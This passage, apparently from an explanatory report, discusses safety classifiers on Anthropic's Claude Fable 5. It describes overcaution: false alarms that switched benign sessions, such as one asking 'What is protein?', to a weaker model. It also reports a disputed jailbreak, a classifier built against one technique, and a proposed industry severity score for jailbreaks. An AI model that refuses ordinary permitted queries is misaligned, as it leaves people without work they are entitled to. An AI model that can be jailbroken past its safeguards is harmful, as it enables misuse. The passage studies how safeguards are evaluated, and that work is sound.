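Those refusal rates come from classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, also had classifiers for cybersecurity. Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger a switch to a weaker model, but users soon reported many false alarms, according to ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes one triggered by the question "What is protein?" Rates per session and per query aren't directly comparable, but these reports show that low refusal rates in one set of subjects may not hold for a broader set.

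Soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak, which shows how hard it is to agree on what counts as a successful attack. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on the model, which led Anthropic to suspend access for everyone. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, attributes the controls to a jailbreak technique and reports that a new classifier blocks it "in over 99% of cases". This figure covers only one known technique, and attackers can look for others.

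The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic then said that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks, according to Quartz (2026). The company is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity score based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it helps with, how easily someone could use it to do harm, and how easily others could discover it. The proposal supports much of Rando and colleagues' first point, because each rating requires judgement, whereas an image test needs only the correct label.
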